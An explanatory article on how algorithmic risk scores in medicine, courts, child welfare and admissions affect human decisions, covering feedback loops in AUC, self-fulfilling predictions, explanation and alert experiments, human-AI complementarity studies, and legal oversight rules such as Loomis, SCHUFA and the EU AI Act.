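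The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data and confirmed the bias in more than 3.5 million patients, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. The company then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. This reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, though Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* puts it at 84%. New York regulators also looked into the product, which Government Technology identifies as Impact Pro.

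Changing what the model predicted corrected most of the error in measuring need, but did not show who would benefit from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assumed the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. If some of the sickest patients needed surgery and the programme offered phone calls from a nurse, selecting patients by illness would enrol people who needed something else, even if illness were measured perfectly.

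### When good treatment makes a model look wrong

Researchers usually check a model by comparing its predictions with what happened, but this comparison can be badly misleading once doctors act on the predictions. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical model that predicts which patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and a steroid to a patient with a high score, and her blood pressure stays normal. The treatment worked, but her high score counts as a false alarm in the hospital's records.

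Accurate predictions can harm patients if doctors use them to withhold treatment from people with a poor prognosis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only the patients who are predicted to live longer. Fast-growing tumours are deadlier but respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most. Those patients die sooner than they would have with radiotherapy, and their deaths match the model's predictions.

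The table gives invented numbers for both cases, with 100 patients in each group. Before the sepsis model, doctors treated nobody early. Treatment halves the risk of shock. Before the cancer model, doctors gave everyone radiotherapy, which helps only patients with fast-growing tumours.

| Invented example | Before the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Septic shock, high-risk patients | 40 | 20 |
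| Septic shock, low-risk patients | 10 | 10 |
| **AUC of the sepsis model** | **0.70** | **0.60** |
| Deaths, fast-growing tumours | 60 | 80 |
| Deaths, slow-growing tumours | 40 | 40 |
| **AUC of the cancer model** | **0.60** | **0.71** |

The sepsis model prevented 20 cases of shock, and its AUC fell because the two groups became more alike. When the cancer model caused 20 deaths, the groups moved further apart and its AUC rose. A hospital that chose models by AUC would wrongly drop the sepsis model and keep the cancer model.

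Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC indicates harm or benefit. If a hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with a good prognosis, a rise in AUC means that the patients who lost treatment are doing worse. If it used to treat nobody and now treats high-risk patients, a fall in AUC means that treatment is helping. These results apply when there are two types of patient, one treatment that everyone or nobody received before, and no change in the mix of patients. Real hospitals rarely meet those conditions, so the results are more useful as a warning about AUC than as a way to tell good models from bad ones.

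They also prove that if a model is calibrated, meaning its percentages are right, both before and after people start using it, then using it has not changed outcomes. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 40% risk, and doctors start treating them because of it. If 40% still have the bad outcome, the treatment had no effect. Otherwise, the percentages can stay right only if the model did not change who got treatment.

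Epic's first sepsis model performed poorly when outside researchers tested it, and van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful use of the model might be part of the reason. That seems unlikely to explain much of the poor performance, since an alert usually prompts doctors to treat sepsis sooner, and a patient they treat promptly still counts as having had sepsis. Poor performance doesn't prove that a model is helping. To find out whether it is, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomises clinicians.

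### Models that learn from their own effects

Updating a model with recent data can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. Balcarcel and colleagues give another hypothetical example, involving a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital reserves the machine for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, and a model gives patients with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. These patients go without the machine and die. When the hospital retrains the model on their deaths, the predicted chance of survival for similar patients falls to 0%. The machine may have improved since the model was first built, but nobody will find out whether it could now save such patients.

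Doctors make self-fulfilling predictions even without a computer, for example when they stop treatment they consider futile and the patient dies. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that developers could give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions had influenced. That would make the model slower to reinforce those predictions, but it would also leave it with fewer cases to learn from. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that such a prediction stops doctors from learning even if the patient would have died anyway, because the death still seems to confirm it.

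Even before anyone uses a model, its predictions can reflect the effects of treatment. In the 1990s, Cooper and colleagues compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, to help decide who needed to be in hospital and who could safely go home. One method learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors had often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well.

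The prediction was accurate for patients who got that care. In a made-up example, 15 in 100 asthma patients with pneumonia would die with ordinary care, but intensive care reduces this to 5. Among pneumonia patients without asthma, 10 in 100 die. A model trained on the hospital's records would correctly predict that asthma patients die half as often as the others. If the hospital then sent them home as low risk, at least 15 in 100 would die. Unlike the cancer model, this one would soon look wrong, but only after more asthma patients had died than it predicted.

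The researchers spotted the error because one of their methods produced rules that a person could read. A neural network, which is much harder to inspect, made more accurate predictions from the same data and could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing. Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the error, because those patients would have had the same treatment.

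Courts can have a milder form of this problem. If a court starts sending text reminders and fewer people miss their hearings, a model trained on older cases will overestimate the risk of everyone it scores. Raji and colleagues call these "zombie predictions". They recommend estimating each person's outcome separately under each available action, so that a doctor could compare how an asthma patient would do at home and in intensive care. This requires data on similar people who got different treatment, and the pneumonia records would have contained few asthma patients sent home.

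### Should agencies stop basing decisions on predictions?

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan make a much broader objection to using machine learning to predict people's futures and then basing decisions about those people on the predictions. They argue that good predictions may not lead to good decisions, that the predicted outcome often fails to capture what matters, and that the people affected have little chance to contest the result. In their view, these problems recur so regularly that better engineering won't remove them. They think developers should have to show that such a system is legitimate before anyone uses it, and that accuracy is not enough to show this.

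All four also helped write the 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, who try to fix the use of predictions rather than reject it. In that paper and in a 2026 follow-up by Raji and colleagues, the researchers argue that agencies should design and test a prediction together with the action it is supposed to guide. Sometimes a prediction is all a decision-maker needs. A rain forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella because everyone already knows what umbrellas do, but few people know what a high-risk label will do for a 14-year-old.

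The best evidence from education for this reply is a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University. Liu and colleagues report that a data-driven advising programme there raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. Advisers in the programme used the data to guide their work with students, whereas Wisconsin's DEWS didn't come with a definite action. But the trial tested the data and the advising together, so it can't show how much the predictions contributed. More advising might have helped even if the university had chosen at random which students received it.

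Kaiser Permanente's hospital alerts similarly support the reply, because they reached nurses and response teams who could treat the patient. The Colorado trial complicates it, because child-protection teams there seem to have benefited from a score without using it to rank families. A tool designed around benefit can still fail. Caseworkers largely ignored the jobseeker tool, although it based its suggestions on estimated treatment effects.

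An agency that gives up prediction must still decide whom to help. Liu and colleagues cite Johnson and Zhang's finding that hand-written priority rules for housing vouchers mixed several aims, including helping people with local ties, meeting health needs and rewarding those whom officials considered deserving. Such rules are easier to understand and argue about than a score, but they too may never have been tested to see whether they direct help to the people it would benefit.

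Critics are right that a high AUC should not be enough to justify using a model. But the strongest objections in this section apply to any way of choosing whom to help without knowing whether the help works, including a caseworker's intuition. It seems better to ask for evidence that a particular prediction and the action taken on it improve outcomes together than to rule out prediction in general.

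Expanding access to a programme may also do more good than improving the predictions used to ration it. Raji and colleagues cite recent studies in which it did. In the example of the three groups, an agency with room for only one group can prevent at most 15 bad outcomes, however well it chooses. With room for two, it would prevent 18 even if it still chose strictly by risk.

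## Which designs and rules change how people use a score?

Agencies can change what staff do with a score by making it harder to ignore. Adding an explanation has had much less effect in experiments, and there is hardly any evidence on whether legal rules about human oversight improve decisions. Some promising changes have little to do with how the score is displayed. Kentucky attached a recommendation to the score, Colorado's teams discussed each report together, and Kaiser's remote nurses checked alerts before anyone on the ward saw them.

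### A different score for the same person

Two equally accurate models can give the same person different scores, so a decision could depend on which model an agency chose. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this on 19,545 real applications to a selective American university. They built two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, one using data from the previous year's applicants and the other using data from the previous two years'. The models had similar AUCs, but they put 73% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, admissions officers saw one score from 1 to 10, produced by a randomly chosen model.

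Where the models disagreed, the higher score averaged about two points above the lower one. The university admitted 4.4% of these applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. Lee and colleagues conclude that decisions hardly depended on the choice of model. Officers clearly did not follow the score mechanically, but the margin of error on the difference runs from a fall of 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.1. Because only about 4% of these applicants got in, a rise of one percentage point would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

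The university never used the score as a cutoff or attached a recommendation to it. Officers read recommendation letters that the models did not have. The experiment can't show whether officers gave the score little weight, or used it but ignored small differences between scores.

It also changed only the number, not the format, so it doesn't show whether users should see a number, a category or a range. No field trial seems to have compared the three. Categories can exaggerate small differences. Kentucky's judges tended to treat defendants one point apart differently if one was labelled "moderate" and the other "high". But people may create categories for themselves. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores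 and paid attention to extreme ones. A range would show the uncertainty better. An applicant who gets 5 from one model and 7 from the other could appear as "5 to 7", which might discourage officers from reading much into a two-point gap but might also give them a reason to ignore the score altogether.

Laboratory studies have compared more ways of presenting a score. In a 2019 experiment reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen asked 1,156 people recruited online to predict whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested, and 732 to predict loan defaults. Some participants saw no score, and some saw a plain number. Others saw the model's prediction already filled in on the form, made their own prediction before seeing the model's, saw a list of the facts behind the score, or learned the true outcome after each prediction.

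Participants who predicted first and then revised did best across the two tasks. Participants did reliably better with a score than without one in every version except the one with feedback. Green and Chen graded each prediction as 1 − (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave a defendant a 30% chance of missing court would get 0.51 if the defendant then missed it. On the court task, participants averaged 0.768 and the model 0.803. In every version, participants failed to adjust how much they relied on the model to how accurate it was, and responded to it in racially biased ways.

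### Do explanations expose a bad model?

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested the common hope that showing users a model's reasons will help them notice when the reasons are bad. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some cases came with predictions from a sound model and others from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that treated old age as a sign of pneumonia. They randomly assigned some clinicians to also see an explanation, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

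| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 |
| Sound model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

The harm from the biased model was much larger than the benefit from the sound one. Explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost with the biased model, and that gain could be due to chance. The study used written cases, and a list of reasons in words might work better than a highlighted X-ray. But a hospital should not count on explanations to protect patients from a biased model.

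Explanations may add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant. In another study in the review, 97 clinicians rated explanations of the same general kind as easy to understand and trustworthy. Those ratings are weak evidence for using explanations, because an explanation that makes people trust a biased model more will make their decisions worse.

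Judges have also seen explanations of the PSA. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), eight judges read a PSA report and decided whether to release the defendant. They decided again after seeing hypothetical scenarios that showed how different facts about the defendant would have changed the recommendation. The scenarios did not change their decisions. The judges thought their job was to decide about the actual defendant.

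An explanation could still help a judge avoid counting the same fact twice, for example by showing that a pending charge has already added points to the score. Green and Chen included explanations partly for this reason, but participants who got them did worse than those who made their own prediction first.

### Alerts that interrupt

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared a pop-up with a quieter notice in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff did not ask every patient about suicide. A model used diagnoses, medicines, past visits and demographics to estimate each patient's chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. The estimate was at least 2% at 596 of 7,732 visits. At about half of these visits, the pop-up opened on the clinician's screen, and at the rest, the words "elevated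 suicide risk score" appeared in the panel that summarises the patient's record.

| | Pop-up | Quiet notice |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment recorded in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The quiet notice seems to have been no better than having no notice, since clinicians had recorded an assessment at 8% of comparable visits the year before. The pop-up clearly changed what clinicians did, although they recorded only about half of the assessments they had chosen to make.

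The 71 clinicians saw an average of about four pop-ups each over six months, too few to cause much alert fatigue. A sepsis alert that fires several times a shift would probably get a lower response rate than the pop-up's 42%.

The trial was also too small to test whether the assessments prevented suicide attempts. The model predicted that about 19 of the 561 patients would attempt suicide within 30 days, but the researchers found no recorded attempts in either group. The model may have overestimated the risk in these clinics, or some patients may have gone elsewhere for treatment. Screening can't explain the difference, because clinicians rarely screened anyone in the group with the quiet notice.

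*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a larger trial of a suicide-risk model in three health systems. Normally, the check there may end if a patient denies suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire, so a model could identify people the questionnaire misses. Whether that helps them depends on what the clinician does next. The pop-ups for kidney injury changed what doctors did, but patients were no better off overall.

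### Does a score change what people care about?

A score could change a judge's decisions by changing her estimate of a defendant's risk or by changing how much that risk worries her. The second would change policy without a legislature's approval. Suppose a judge jails half of the defendants who she thinks have a 40% chance of missing court. A score might raise her estimate for one of them to 50%, so that she treats him as riskier. Or it might leave her estimate at 40% but make her worry more about missed hearings, so that she starts jailing 60% of defendants at that level of risk.

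Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tried to separate the two with 2,140 people recruited online. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, and the others considered applications for government home-improvement loans. In each setting, some participants saw a risk score and others did not. Most made yes-or-no decisions about 30 people, while the rest predicted the risk for 40. Nobody did both, because asking for a prediction would itself draw attention to risk. Instead, the researchers used the average prediction for each case as an estimate of how risky the people making decisions thought it was. They then fitted this equation, shown here without the terms for repeated measurements:

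log-odds of jail or refusal = a + b × risk + c × shown + d × (risk × shown)

Here "risk" is the perceived risk, and "shown" is 1 if the participant saw a score and 0 otherwise. If a score only changes people's predictions, c and d should be zero. In the loans task c was positive, so participants who saw a score refused more applications at every level of perceived risk. In the court task d was positive, so the chance of jail rose faster with perceived risk when participants saw a score. Compared with Green and Chen's simulation of a score that changed only the predictions, the shift in priorities cut government aid by 8.3% and widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. Participants did not seem to notice that their thinking had changed, according to Government Technology.

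A laboratory study with lay participants can show that a score can shift people's priorities, and it lets an agency compare designs before putting real defendants at risk. We can't infer from it how much a judge's priorities would shift, because these participants spent about 19 minutes on written profiles and their decisions didn't affect anyone's freedom. Green and Chen reply that judges share many of the biases of laypeople, and that earlier experiments of this kind matched what judges did in practice.

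The estimate of perceived risk is another weakness. Participants who made predictions earned a bonus for accuracy and those who made decisions did not, so the two groups may have followed the score to different degrees. That difference could look like a change in priorities.

Evidence from judges is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it. Risk information made the 340 judges in Skeem's experiment harsher towards a poor defendant, and Virginia's judges became less lenient towards young people after the state introduced its tool. But in both cases the judges may have changed their estimates of risk rather than their priorities.

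### When does a person with AI beat both alone?

In experiments, a person working with a model has, on average, done worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23 (margin of error 0.07 to 0.39). Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

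People and the AI together outperformed either alone, by 0.46, when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was better. One research team found both patterns with AIs of equal accuracy.

| Share of correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

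Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust it. That would fit the mid-Atlantic bail judges, most of whom did worse than the algorithm and misused the extra information they had. Showing users an explanation, or how confident the AI was, made no significant difference. The result for showing confidence is the closest thing to evidence on whether displaying uncertainty helps.

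Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. But the new analysis left out simple predictive models, so that finding may not apply to a bail score from 1 to 6.

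If the law requires a judge to make the decision, the court needs to know whether she decides better with the score than without it, not whether she and the score together outperform the better of the two alone. In most of these experiments, people did better with the AI than without it. But the experiments measured performance on a defined task, whereas a judge may have several aims.

Another approach is to design the advice around people's weaknesses. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, asked online participants to make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions and varied the algorithm that advised them. They designed the best version on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. Participants who used it did better than participants without advice and any of the algorithms alone. To copy this, an agency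 would first have to find out where its staff go wrong.

### What the law requires

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had considered his COMPAS scores, whose formula he could not examine. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that judges may not use such scores to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

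Any pre-sentence report that includes COMPAS scores must also carry a written warning. It has to tell the judge that:

- the company keeps the method of calculation secret
- the scores rest on data about groups
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's own population
- some studies had questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- such tools need regular checking and updating

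No trial seems to have tested whether the warning changes sentences. It may not, because a judge who learns that a score may be biased still can't tell whether it is wrong about a particular defendant. The duty to give independent reasons may also be easy to meet, as the duty to justify money bail was in Kentucky.

European data-protection law generally forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person, with exceptions for consent, contracts and specific laws. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered whether this rule covers credit scoring. SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores, argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or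 end a contract. Otherwise, applicants could be left without protection, because the lender can't explain the score and the scoring company says it made no decision.

Under the judgment, the rule can still cover a score when a human makes the final decision. But it may be hard to prove that someone draws strongly on a score. The obvious evidence is that they rarely override it, though they may have reached the same conclusions independently.

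Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's high-risk category includes some systems used to decide on public benefits or to predict offending. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it isn't working properly, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

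These duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as decisions on benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as many medical devices.

### Do oversight rules protect people or the tool?

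Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green reviewed 41 policies and found that they require people to do things they mostly can't, such as recognising when a model is wrong. The promise of oversight also makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed tool, and the official who signed the decision may take the blame when the tool fails. Green would instead require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

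Poland's job centres fit this argument well. Their rushed counsellors rarely corrected the tool, and the ministry cited the small number of corrections as proof that the tool worked. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Sele and Chugunova, in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

One reply is that people can oversee a model if they have what they need to do it. Allegheny's screeners, who had families' records, often didn't follow the faulty scores that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied. A human can also listen to someone who thinks a score is wrong, which matters even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate on average. These are good reasons to keep a human involved, but they don't show that a particular agency has given its staff what they need to oversee a model.

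A stronger reply is to test the tool and its users together before adopting it, which is compatible with Green's demand for evidence. Imai and colleagues showed in Utah that researchers can do this with judges and real cases. Medicine has more experience with such trials, but Raji and Liu cite a 2022 survey that found only 41 randomised trials of machine-learning tools in healthcare, and problems with how researchers reported them. A trial also measures a tool's effect only while it runs. A short trial in Kentucky or Virginia would have overstated the lasting effect, because judges there gradually moved back towards their old habits.

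Agencies can detect that kind of drift by monitoring overrides after adoption. They can sometimes tell from the raw override rate alone that a policy isn't working. A federal judge who ruled against the cash-bail system in Harris County, Texas, found that local judges had departed from recommendations to release people as much as 66% of the time. An agency would learn more by withholding the score in a small random share of cases.

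Suppose a county receives 10,000 reports of child abuse or neglect a year, investigates about 30% of them, and withholds the score for 5% of all reports. The 500 reports without a score would be enough to estimate the score's effect on the investigation rate to within about four percentage points. Estimating its effect on rare outcomes such as serious injuries would require far more reports, so small counties would have to pool their data.
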